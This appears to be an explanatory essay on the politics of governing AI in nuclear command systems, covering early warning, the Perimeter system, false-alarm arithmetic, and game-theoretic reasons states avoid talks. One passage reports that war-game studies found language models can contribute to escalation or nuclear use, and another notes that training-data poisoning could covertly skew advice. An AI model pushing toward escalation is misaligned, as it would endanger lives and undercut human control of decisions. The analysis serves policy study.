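# Political obstacles to multi-stakeholder dialogue on AI and nuclear risk

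## What are talks on AI and nuclear weapons about, and who takes part?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. All nine are interested in artificial intelligence (AI) for their armed forces. For several years, governments, companies and independent experts have tried to discuss what could go wrong when AI is used in or around nuclear forces, and which uses states ought to rule out. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) found no governance framework devoted solely to this subject. It comes up as a side issue in meetings about nuclear weapons or military AI.

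According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), public discussion tends to start with an algorithm that launches a nuclear weapon on its own. Governments have found that scenario fairly easy to disavow, though they have not formally committed to renouncing it. Most of the difficulty arises before a launch decision, in the systems leaders use to learn whether an attack is under way and how long they have to respond.

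### From the sensor to the launch order

Those systems are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which includes the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. If a rival fires a missile, satellites detect the heat of its engine, and ground radars pick it up later in flight. Software calculates where the missile came from and where it is heading, and officers check the result. If they believe the warning, commanders and advisers brief whoever has the authority to use nuclear weapons. In the United States that is the president, and in India it is a political council advised by an executive council. Crews in silos, submarines or aircraft receive the decision as a coded order and carry it out.

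Software has been part of this path since the cold war. SIPRI (2024) describes the older kind as rule-based, meaning that engineers specify in advance what counts as a launch. The program therefore behaves predictably, and a specialist can trace why it gave a particular answer. A machine-learning model instead extracts statistical patterns from many examples and applies them to new data. It can handle inputs that no rule covers, but the reasons for its output are hard to reconstruct. Today's talks are mostly about machine learning.

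The first place AI could be used is early warning. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American warning systems are already semi-automated, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Faster processing might give a leader more time, but it might also produce a convincing false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be wrong. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) cite the case in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* as a warning about immature and poorly tested systems.

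The next place is decision support, meaning systems that gather, sort and present information or options to the people who decide. A human still makes the choice, but does so using information that software has selected and arranged. People under pressure may accept that information too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. There have also been very few nuclear crises, so a model meant to advise on one has little data to learn from. Most governments endorse "human control" in some form, but states differ on which of the steps before the decision it covers.

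AI could also help with targeting, for instance by tracking a truck-mounted missile launcher and updating the aim as it moves. It could steer the delivery system too. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle designed to travel without a crew, and in February 2024 President Vladimir Putin said its testing was nearly complete. The United States has designed its new B-21 bomber to fly with or without a crew. As of October 2025, Su and colleagues knew of no autonomous nuclear weapon system in operation.

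Outsiders cannot tell how much of this has gone beyond experiment. Because nuclear programmes disclose so little, SIPRI inferred the likely nuclear uses largely from what armed forces disclose about AI in general, and it cautioned that adoption is not inevitable. Countries also define NC3 differently. In American usage it includes planning, decision-making and the direction of forces, while in China it refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems. Two delegations can therefore agree to keep AI out of NC3 but mean different things by it.

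### How weapons without a nuclear warhead come into it

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with something worse. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive a first attack to retaliate. Specialists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. To protect it, states put missiles on submarines and trucks, which are hard for a rival to find and destroy. When every side trusts its own second strike, none has a reason to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear force. This condition is called strategic stability.

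AI could undermine nuclear deterrence even if it is kept out of nuclear weapons systems, because it could make submarines and mobile missile launchers easier to find. Finding a submarine mostly means picking out a faint pattern in a huge amount of sensor data, which machine learning does well. SIPRI reports that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States are looking into AI that would speed up sonar analysis so that they can track Chinese submarines. In their October 2025 report, Su and colleagues cite researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing who describe growing Chinese and Russian concern that better tracking will expose mobile launchers. They also cite a 2024 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, whose author feared for American submarines and proposed road-mobile missiles as insurance. A state that doubts it could retaliate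 after a nuclear attack may be tempted to fire early in a crisis, and it may also want new missiles, as the Livermore study illustrates.

In May 2025, during a short war with Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to a Pakistani account, the missiles used AI-based guidance. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later claimed that the country had had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had reason to make the episode sound alarming, but even several minutes would have been a short time for that decision. In June, Ukrainian drones damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear force. Wan, who directs SIPRI's work on weapons of mass destruction, writes in *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk* that AI had probably helped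 to train the drones. Wan finds this entanglement of conventional and nuclear missions arguably more worrying than AI inside NC3, which has taken up most of the discussion so far.

If he is right, the nine nuclear-armed states cannot deal with the problem by themselves. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons.

### The parties

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States count as nuclear-weapon states under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Diplomats call them the P5 because they are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are outside the treaty, so a discussion among its members leaves out four of the nine states with nuclear weapons.

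American allies such as Japan and most NATO members have no nuclear weapons but rely on American ones for protection. They have an interest in how American NC3 works, and the United States might consult them before using it. Most other states have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. Governments without nuclear weapons have been among the most persistent in raising the risks of new technology. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons urged all nuclear-armed states to keep theirs under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

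AI companies build the most capable systems, mainly for civilian customers, but they can become involved in military uses without choosing to. Su and colleagues note that in 2024 China's armed forces built a tool for intelligence analysis and decision support from a language model that the American company Meta had released to the public. Military contractors, by contrast, seek such work. The French arms manufacturer Thales is developing language models for military intelligence and command with France's atomic energy commission. Rhombus Power, an American firm, claims to have alerted US government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. Both projects affect what commanders know and how quickly they learn it, though neither puts AI in charge of a nuclear weapon.

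Researchers supply much of the analysis, some of them with government money, as when Germany's foreign ministry paid for the SIPRI studies. Campaigners want binding rules. The coalition Stop Killer Robots, for example, calls for new international law to ensure human control over the use of force. Its main concern is autonomous weapons in general, and nuclear forces are a small part of its agenda.

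### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and talks between people who hold no office Track 2. Track 1.5 talks include both groups, usually with the officials attending in a personal capacity. Officials who speak for a state say little that their superiors have not approved. A retired general or a computer scientist can speculate about how a system might fail, but cannot make commitments on a government's behalf.

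Official (Track 1) talks do not require a standing forum. In November 2026 the Trump administration surprised many observers by pushing for discussions on nuclear reductions during a summit in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, according to Höller (2026), in *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi*. On the unofficial side, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, proposes steps their two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Some programmes are closer to schooling than diplomacy. Murphy, in *Two Black Boxes*, recounts a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with a group from a policy training programme, and concludes that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to understand each other's fields.

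For the standing forums, the two things to know are who belongs and whether a single objection can stop a decision.

| Forum | Members | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| NPT Review Conference, about every five years | Nearly all states, including the P5; India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are outside | Consensus, so one objection can block the final document |
| P5 process, occasional and mostly confidential consultations | Officials of the P5 | No formal rule; a joint step needs all five |
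| First Committee of the UN General Assembly, on disarmament and international security | All UN members, including all nine nuclear-armed states | Majority vote on resolutions that do not bind states |
| REAIM, summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, since 2023 | Governments that choose to attend, with companies and experts | Each government decides whether to endorse a non-binding text |
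| TPNW, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021 | 75 states, none of them nuclear-armed | Members decide among themselves; two-thirds of them can amend the treaty |

The forums' rules produce very different results. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a vote about thirty states short of the full UN membership, which was more than enough because the General Assembly decides by majority. NPT conferences work by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked the text there. The P5 can talk privately, and were still consulting in the autumn of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), but they control only five of the nine nuclear arsenals. Companies have a regular seat only at REAIM, where a government that dislikes the text can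 decline to endorse it. No forum in the table includes both the companies and all nine nuclear-armed states and can also make binding decisions. Wan complains more broadly that the platforms for strategic and nuclear issues revolve around the traditional powers and leave little space for anyone else.

### SIPRI's explanation

In March 2025 Su and colleagues set out, in cautious terms, political reasons why AI in nuclear forces is so hard to govern. Nuclear-armed states can see AI as a chance to strengthen their nuclear capabilities, and may be reluctant to join early talks on reducing the risks if they think the talks would get in the way. Multi-stakeholder dialogue, which includes companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments, is difficult because military nuclear programmes are sensitive and there is political strife in the nuclear forums. It is also not yet settled which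 forum is the right one.

These obstacles can reinforce each other. A government that hopes for an advantage has little reason to relax its secrecy. The choice of forum also affects what states can agree on. The P5 might reject a limit agreed among NPT members because it would not bind India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. Moving the subject to the UN's disarmament bodies creates a different problem, because some states without nuclear weapons see talk of "risk reduction" as a way to make having them look normal.

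This explanation of state behavior is a hypothesis, and parts of it rest on thin evidence. Su and colleagues cite Russia's reported reluctance to discuss a shared P5 commitment to human control over nuclear use as evidence that expected gains discourage engagement. Their source is a statement by the United States, a rival of Russia that had proposed the commitment. Any reluctance could also have had other motives, such as hostility over the war in Ukraine or a wish to deny the United States a diplomatic success.

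The same study contains a competing explanation. States have no agreed definition of AI, and adding AI to a weapon may not change anything an inspector or a satellite could see. Even rivals on good terms would therefore struggle to write a rule, let alone check that the other side was following it. If these technical problems are the main obstacle, better relations would do less to produce agreement than the political argument implies.

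There is also evidence against the political argument. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over nuclear use in November 2024, when expected gains, secrecy and strife were all present. Perry World House suspects that agreements may be easier to reach on AI in the nuclear domain than on other nuclear questions or other uses of AI. Its analysts accept that rapid technical change and the involvement of private firms are obstacles, but think they are often overstated. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would have years to take effect before the capabilities it covered had settled. Much of the technology is commercial in origin, so its standards and tests are already partly public and easier to cite in an agreement than anything in a classified programme.

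## Why might a nuclear-armed state want AI in its nuclear forces?

SIPRI's explanation holds only if nuclear-armed states expect AI to strengthen their forces. Some of the officers who run those forces say it will. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command and is responsible for the American nuclear arsenal, told a military intelligence conference that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly "will have a profound, possibly existential advantage". He was referring to sensing, planning, logistics and command across the armed forces, and added that AI would not replace humans in key decisions. For nuclear forces in particular, advocates mostly hope AI will provide more time and help weapons and orders survive an attack.

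### What advocates expect to gain

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take much less. Detecting the launch, checking it and briefing the president use up part of that time, and advocates want faster software to shorten those steps. Agahi points to the growing volume of data from satellites and radars, which analysts may struggle to process during a crisis. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has announced plans for software that would combine these sources and find connections that people might miss. Correll expects AI to detect a change in a rival's behaviour long before an analyst would, giving intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders.

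Advocates want warnings to be more accurate as well as faster. In 2024 the American arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software estimates whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Agahi adds that a program could compare the heat of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles. It could also look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor, which would help because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

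Orders must reach the forces even after an attack has destroyed some of the radios, cables and satellites that carry them. According to SIPRI, rule-based software already helps find robust communication routes and transmit launch orders. A learning system might cope better with damage that its designers did not foresee. In a speech published by U.S. Strategic Command in October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, spoke of "exploring all possible technologies" to modernise NC3 and keep a competitive edge. A paper from the Federation of American Scientists (2026) argues that new hardware and software will not be enough, and that the United States should use AI to make NC3 more resilient while keeping it under meaningful human control.

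Better targeting appeals to strong and weak states for different reasons. A state with many accurate missiles could use AI to track a rival's mobile launchers and destroy them before they fire, while a state with few missiles would care more about getting them past the rival's defences. Su and colleagues mention software that helps choose the best course of action when a weapon meets missile defences. If that works, a small force becomes a more convincing deterrent without adding missiles.

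AI could also help a state protect its second strike. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) summarises the 2018 Tsinghua University report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng that described the fears for mobile launchers. Chen and Zhu argued that AI could upset deterrence merely by making retaliation less credible, but they also saw ways to respond. A state could strengthen its missile silos, deceive the enemy about where its forces are, or use adversarial networks, in which one AI model learns to produce fakes that another mistakes for the real thing.

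Chen and Zhu also thought that AI could have a calming effect. Distrustful nuclear rivals have to guess at each other's intentions, and better reconnaissance would give their leaders more credible information. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University similarly argued in 2022 that more reliable early warning would reduce misjudgement. These academics do not speak for the Chinese government, but their hopes are close to those of the American officers.

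### The fear of missing a real attack

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). Public discussion concentrates on false positives because one could start a nuclear war. Military planners also have to worry about false negatives, particularly if they doubt that their weapons would survive an attack.

A simple model shows why the balance differs between states. Suppose an alarm has probability *p* of being real. Let *M* be what a state loses by waiting if the attack is real, and *F* what it loses by firing if the attack is not. Firing at once looks better than waiting only when

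*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

*F*, the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake, is enormous for every state, but *M* varies. A state with submarines hidden at sea loses little by waiting, because it can still retaliate after the explosions. A state that keeps its few missiles at known sites might lose all of them. If *F* is ten times *M*, firing is the better choice in the model only when the alarm is at least 91% likely to be real. If the two are equal, 50% is enough. No leader is likely to do this sum in a crisis, but it explains how a state that feels weaker could rationally accept a riskier system. It also shows that making weapons harder to destroy, which lowers *M*, would reduce some of the pressure to accept such a system.

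The Soviet Union's Perimeter system grew out of the same fear. By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders worried that American missiles, including new ones in West Germany, might kill them before they could give an order. Perimeter went on duty in 1985. After the cold war, former Soviet officers, including Valery Yarynich, who had worked on the system, described how it operated. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, while other equipment checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If the system detected explosions and the links were dead, authority would pass to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country, radioing launch orders to the surviving missiles.

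In Yarynich's account, Perimeter's crew still had to act, although Western writers named the system "Dead Hand" and have often described it as fully automatic. He defended Perimeter as a way to slow things down, since a leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. That is a serious argument for some kinds of automation, but it depends on the sensors and communication links not failing together for a reason other than an attack, and on a few isolated officers recognising such a failure if it happened. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could reassure Soviet leaders but could not deter the United States.

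A state can also deal with the fear by planning to fire before the enemy's warheads land, which specialists call launch on warning. The United States keeps this option, although its officials tend to call it "launch under attack" and say they would rely on several independent sensors. Outside analysts apply both terms to Russia. American officials believe China may be moving toward launch on warning, partly because it has built many new silos. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate within a few minutes, before an enemy's weapons had landed. Some analysts see early signs of this in India too, because it has put Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which let it attach the warheads in advance.

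AI could plausibly support launch on warning, which needs fast and reliable sensors. Several states are exploring AI for early warning, and several have or may want the ability to launch on warning. The connection between the two is an inference, and in October 2025 Su and colleagues noted that nobody had yet directly associated AI with launch-on-warning efforts. A government might equally use better warning to wait longer, as many advocates of AI say it should.

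### Forty-five seconds in Rawalpindi

India and Pakistan are neighbours, so their leaders have far less time to assess an incoming missile than American or Russian leaders do. When India struck the air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds, according to a Pakistani adviser. Su and colleagues take this figure from an Indian newspaper, but it is plausible, because a BrahMos missile travels roughly a kilometre a second and a radar that detected it 30 to 45 kilometres away would have given that much warning.

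Su and colleagues conclude that Pakistan now has a significant incentive to use more AI in its nuclear-related responses. That seems right for some tasks. Software could identify the type of missile and predict its target faster than an officer could, perhaps giving people at a targeted base time to take cover. But however fast it ran, it could not tell whether the missile carried conventional explosives or a nuclear warhead, because the radar track looks the same in either case.

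Pakistan also had no need to decide on nuclear retaliation within 45 seconds, because one missile, even a nuclear one, was unlikely to destroy its whole arsenal. The danger would have been greater if Pakistan's leaders had believed the strike was the start of an attempt to disable their command system. The episode therefore gives Pakistan at least as much reason to spread out its commanders and communications, so that it could wait before responding, as to automate its response.

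### Petrov and the arithmetic of false alarms

Petrov's false alarm came on 26 September 1983, a few weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. The computer that processed data from the Oko satellites reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov later said he had not believed the report because a real first strike would have involved many more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. He also said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the heat of missile engines.

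Supporters of AI can argue that a well-trained program would learn to recognise sunlight on clouds. Sceptics can answer that Petrov relied partly on his expectation of how a nuclear war would begin, which no satellite could have given him. A calculation with invented figures shows why both are right.

Suppose the probability of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99% of real attacks, and on a day without an attack it has a one in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm, or about one false alarm every 27 years. Over 100 million days, there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. So even with a system that sounds very good, an alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real (99 out of 10,099).

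The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case, over 100 million days | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Detection rises from 99% to 99.9% | 99.9 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| False-alarm rate falls tenfold | 99 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| Crisis: daily chance of attack is one in 1,000 | 99,000 | about 9,990 | about 91% |

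Northrop Grumman's software is meant to bring improvements like this tenfold fall in false alarms. Officers would face a false alarm about once in 270 years instead of once in 27, and an alarm would be nine times as likely to be real. That is a good argument for adoption. But ten out of eleven alarms would still be false, so a leader who treated one as proof would very likely be making a terrible mistake.

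An engineer can cut false alarms by making a warning system harder to trigger, but then it will miss more attacks. Advocates hope that AI will reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. If it cannot, someone has to choose which to reduce, and a government that most fears missing an attack may accept more false alarms.

The crisis figures assume the same equipment as the first row, but an alarm goes from almost certainly false to probably real because somebody has judged that war is much more likely. That judgement depends on politics, such as what the rival wants and whether its leaders are bluffing. If it is wrong, the 91% is wrong too, and better sensors cannot fix that. Agahi similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch, but that deciding whether the launch is a genuine threat requires understanding the political and military situation.

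A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. With the starting figures, the chance that an attack reported by the satellite is real is about 1%. If a radar with the same error rates but independent errors also reports an attack, the chance rises to about 99%. Petrov's radars, which showed no attack, were valuable because they provided this kind of independent check. AI that merges all the data into one assessment could weaken this safeguard, because a single software fault might corrupt both sensors' readings. Armed forces that want the benefits of merging data would do well to keep an unmerged version for checking.

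### What is known about adoption

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says that automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades and predicts that the use of machine learning will grow. The current extent of integration is much less clear. An expert workshop that the institute held in April 2025 showed that substantial work was still needed to understand its scope and scale, according to the institute's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2*. SIPRI found that all nine nuclear-armed states continued to strengthen their arsenals in 2025, but a new missile or warhead is not in itself evidence that a state is using AI.

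The United States has disclosed the most. In March 2025 Cotton told Congress that Strategic Command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making". As Saalman records, Cotton also said the command needed data scientists and better computing platforms, and described bringing AI into nuclear systems as an opportunity. He seemed to be describing a plan more than a working capability. He repeated a commitment from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of nuclear policy, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" seems to extend the commitment to warning and advice. The Trump administration did not publish a new review in 2025, so it is unclear how firmly that policy still stands.

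American policy since then has pushed for faster adoption of AI across the armed forces. *Pentagon Reveals New AI 'Acceleration' Strategy* (Machi, 2026) reports on a plan to use AI in all military functions and stay ahead of rivals. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, says that missile defences and space-based tracking "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to counter faster and more manoeuvrable weapons. Although neither statement is about nuclear command, both make the use of AI there more likely, because the same satellites can serve missile defence and nuclear warning.

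Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, including the use of AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack. Their account is probably a better guide to current practice than Correll's speech, in which he described what he hoped to have and acknowledged that the United States was "not where we need to be yet". Some of the clearest official evidence concerns the weapons themselves. A strategy released in March 2024 by the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, covers the use of AI to speed up design, simulate performance, inspect parts and monitor the stockpile, none of which affects how fast a president must decide.

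Russia has said less. In a December 2024 interview, Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commands its land-based nuclear missiles, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because his forces had not yet fully studied the AI technologies they were introducing, even for some routine operations. Su and colleagues rightly treat the interview as a sign of caution. But Karakaev also confirmed that Russia's missile force is introducing some AI, and the word "currently" leaves room for a change of mind. SIPRI also cites reports that Russia is developing AI control for its S-500 air-defence system, designed to shoot down aircraft and missiles.

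China's November 2025 white paper on arms control describes a "lean and effective" nuclear force with better early warning, command and control, and rapid response. It also says that all relevant weapons systems should be under human control. Saalman points out that this is broader and vaguer than China's 2024 statement with the United States, which referred specifically to nuclear weapons. The white paper does not announce AI in Chinese NC3, but outside analysts reason that China's growing network of radars and satellites will produce more data than people can handle, and that AI would be the natural way to sort it. Technical and press reports also suggest that China uses AI in missile guidance, radars and bombers. Saalman finds these reports useful for comparing countries, but they vary in quality, and a feature in a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads may have been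 designed for conventional war.

When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in NC3 in February 2025, Britain's defence ministry said that research was under way to understand and reduce the risks of AI in sensitive applications. This answer neither confirmed nor ruled out the use of AI in NC3. France, Britain and the United States jointly endorsed human control over nuclear decisions in 2022. France has also stressed the need for a human chain of command in debates about autonomous weapons.

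India's official documents on military AI focus on borders, terrorism and conventional war. A 2022 survey by its defence production department lists a wide range of applications but never uses the word "nuclear", and Saalman has met a "concerted refusal" from Indian envoys to discuss the subject. But India plans to launch 50 surveillance satellites that use AI, according to SIPRI. These could help it find Chinese or Pakistani missiles, whether or not that is their main purpose. Pakistan has mostly explored military AI without linking it to nuclear weapons, though it endorsed a statement on human control at the 2024 REAIM summit.

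Israel and North Korea have no clear official position, but a 2022 North Korean law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law may refer to standing orders to officers rather than a machine, but like Perimeter, it reflects a fear of losing the leadership.

### Where the case is weakest

The shortage of data weakens some uses of AI more than others. States test missiles and launch satellites often enough to provide many examples of what a launch looks like. Nuclear crises are too rare to provide enough examples, so developers of decision-support systems may turn to large language models, which learn from general text. According to Su and colleagues, several studies and war games have found that such models can contribute to escalation or even nuclear use. Because a simulated crisis is a poor substitute for a real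 one, these results do not prove that a purpose-built decision-support system would behave the same way, but they make it hard to justify relying on one.

SIPRI adds that poor data, inadequate hardware and a weak industrial base can slow adoption. These problems will tend to be worst in poorer states, some of which also have the strongest reasons to fear a surprise attack. A government in that position could wait, or it could deploy a system that a richer state would reject as unsafe.

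Another difficulty is that machine learning is opaque. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance, has warned that this opacity would lead people to doubt a nuclear control system's decisions in an emergency. It also makes sabotage harder to notice, because an attacker could skew the model's advice by corrupting its training data, and the commander might see nothing unusual. That is a strong reason to keep rule-based software for the most critical steps.

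Doubt might at least make people careful, but they may also rely on AI too much, which is known as automation bias. Agahi cites the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 as a warning. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, in a campaign that used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets. AI's role in the error is still disputed, so the strike is better evidence of the harm speed can do when people do not check old intelligence than of automation bias.

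Over-reliance could cancel out a technical improvement, as the invented warning system shows. Suppose leaders act on one in a hundred false alarms when the system is crude. If AI cuts the number of false alarms tenfold, but people come to trust it so much that they act on one in ten, the risk of a mistaken launch stays the same. Petrov distrusted Oko partly because it was new. An officer whose system had worked perfectly for decades might find it much harder to disagree with it, and a promise to keep a human in the loop does not address that problem. Training with deliberate false alarms might help, as might fail-safe reviews, in which a government looks for ways its own systems could cause a mistaken launch.

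Finally, rivals will react, because tracking software that one state sees as insurance may look to its neighbour like preparation for a first strike. Pakistan has worked on missiles that carry several warheads each, partly in response to Indian missile defences that Pakistani analysts say use AI. Hoping to stay ahead in such a contest can also make states less willing to accept early limits. Chen and Zhu feared that an arms race would force countries to deploy unsafe AI, and that leaders would end up choosing between attacking too soon and losing the war.

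Some of the remedies carry the same risk. Chen and Zhu suggested that a state could protect its missiles by attacking the enemy's sensors or feeding them false information. This might well keep the missiles safe, but it would also leave the enemy's leaders with worse information during a crisis, and they could take the sudden loss of a warning satellite as the first move in a nuclear attack.

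## Why might the hope of an advantage put states off early talks?

A government that expects AI to strengthen its nuclear forces could still discuss the dangers with its rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over missiles for years while building more of them. The argument of Su and colleagues therefore holds only if the government also believes it would lose something by talking.

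A state that hopes to gain an advantage has some reason to think early talks could get in the way. Talking about risks can easily lead to talking about limits, and a government that has helped describe a danger will find it awkward to build the dangerous system afterwards. The questions it asks may show the other side what it is working on, and critics can quote even a non-binding pledge against it.

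### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's effort to protect itself makes another state feel less safe. The second state responds, the first takes the response as a sign of hostility, and both can end up worse off although neither wanted a contest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article that disputes the idea of an AI arms race, cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who thinks "security dilemma" describes AI competition much more accurately than "arms race" does. Governments in a security dilemma might prefer to stop competing if they could be sure the other side would stop too, which gives them more to discuss than governments that simply want to win.

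AI is prone to this problem because the same software can protect or threaten. A program that picks out faint sounds in sonar data could warn a navy that someone is following its missile submarines, or it could help that navy follow a rival's. A rival that sees the investment has to guess its purpose. In a policy brief, the European Leadership Network (2025) argues that shifts in deterrence depend on how states perceive such changes and what countermeasures they take. If so, even a tracking program that barely works could prompt a military build-up.

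Each government tends to regard its own programme as defensive, so a proposal to limit it can look like an attempt to keep the country vulnerable. A state that is behind may fear that limits would keep it behind. Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, warns that vague discussion in such talks of AI as a revolutionary danger may feed hype, which raises apprehension and gives states another reason to race. Many governments already have national strategies for leading in AI, and talks that seem to restrict innovation would give them less reason to cooperate.

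Rand also expects states to ask for something in return. A state might refuse to discuss AI in its command system unless its rival cut the missiles that threaten its second strike. That demand is fair if the state wants faster decisions because its own missiles are vulnerable, but it makes a modest agreement about software depend on a much harder one about missiles.

### Two states deciding whether to adopt

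A game with invented payoffs shows how two states can reach a result that neither likes. States A and B each choose either to adopt AI in their nuclear forces or to show restraint. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by restraining. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by restraining. Adopting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore adopt and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a friendly conversation does not change it because the payoffs stay the same.

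The table leaves out accidents. Suppose that any state that adopts also bears an expected accident cost, *c*. A lone adopter now gets 4 − *c*, and two adopters get 2 − *c* each. A prefers restraint if

3 > 4 − *c* when B restrains, and 1 > 2 − *c* when B adopts.

Both conditions hold when *c* is greater than 1. If *c* is 1.5, for example, A does better by showing restraint even if B goes ahead, so A needs neither a treaty nor trust in B to choose restraint.

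Each government has to act on its own estimate of *c*, the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm. Suppose two governments have identical technology and ambitions, and both put the harm at 50. One thinks the probability is 1%, which makes *c* 0.5, so it adopts. The other thinks it is 3%, which makes *c* 1.5, so it restrains. Evidence about how these systems fail could therefore change a state's policy without any bargain over limits, which is a good argument for early technical talks and for rigorous testing at home. Alexandra Bell (2024), in *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, described one American effort of this kind, the Failsafe review, an independent study of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems that Congress ordered partly because of new technologies.

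A nuclear accident would probably also hurt the rival. If each adopter inflicts a harm of 2 on the other side and *c* is only 0.5, both states still adopt, because neither counts the harm it does to the other. Each ends up with −0.5, whereas mutual restraint would have given each 3. Better information about a state's own risk would not be enough here. The two sides would need to bargain, since each would be asking the other to give up something that looks worthwhile to the other.

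The numbers may also differ for a state that fears losing its second strike. Suppose that *c* is 1.5 again, that the harm to the rival is ignored, and that a state left behind gets 0 instead of 1. The state then prefers restraint if its rival restrains (3 against 2.5), but adoption if its rival adopts (0.5 against 0). If both states have these preferences, each should restrain only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about the race to artificial superintelligence, calls such situations trust dilemmas and describes them as relatively common in arms races. Such dilemmas also give some support to the suggestion by Su and colleagues that states at a strategic disadvantage may accept the risks of AI. Such a state could believe the system is dangerous and still adopt it because it expects its rival to.

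### The fear that a rival will cheat

In the original game, two states that keep a promise of restraint get 3 each. If one secretly adopts, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A government that expects such cheating may refuse to sign, or may avoid the talks altogether, since walking out of a negotiation looks worse than never having joined. Inspections are the usual remedy for cheating, but software inside a secret weapons programme is very hard to inspect. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

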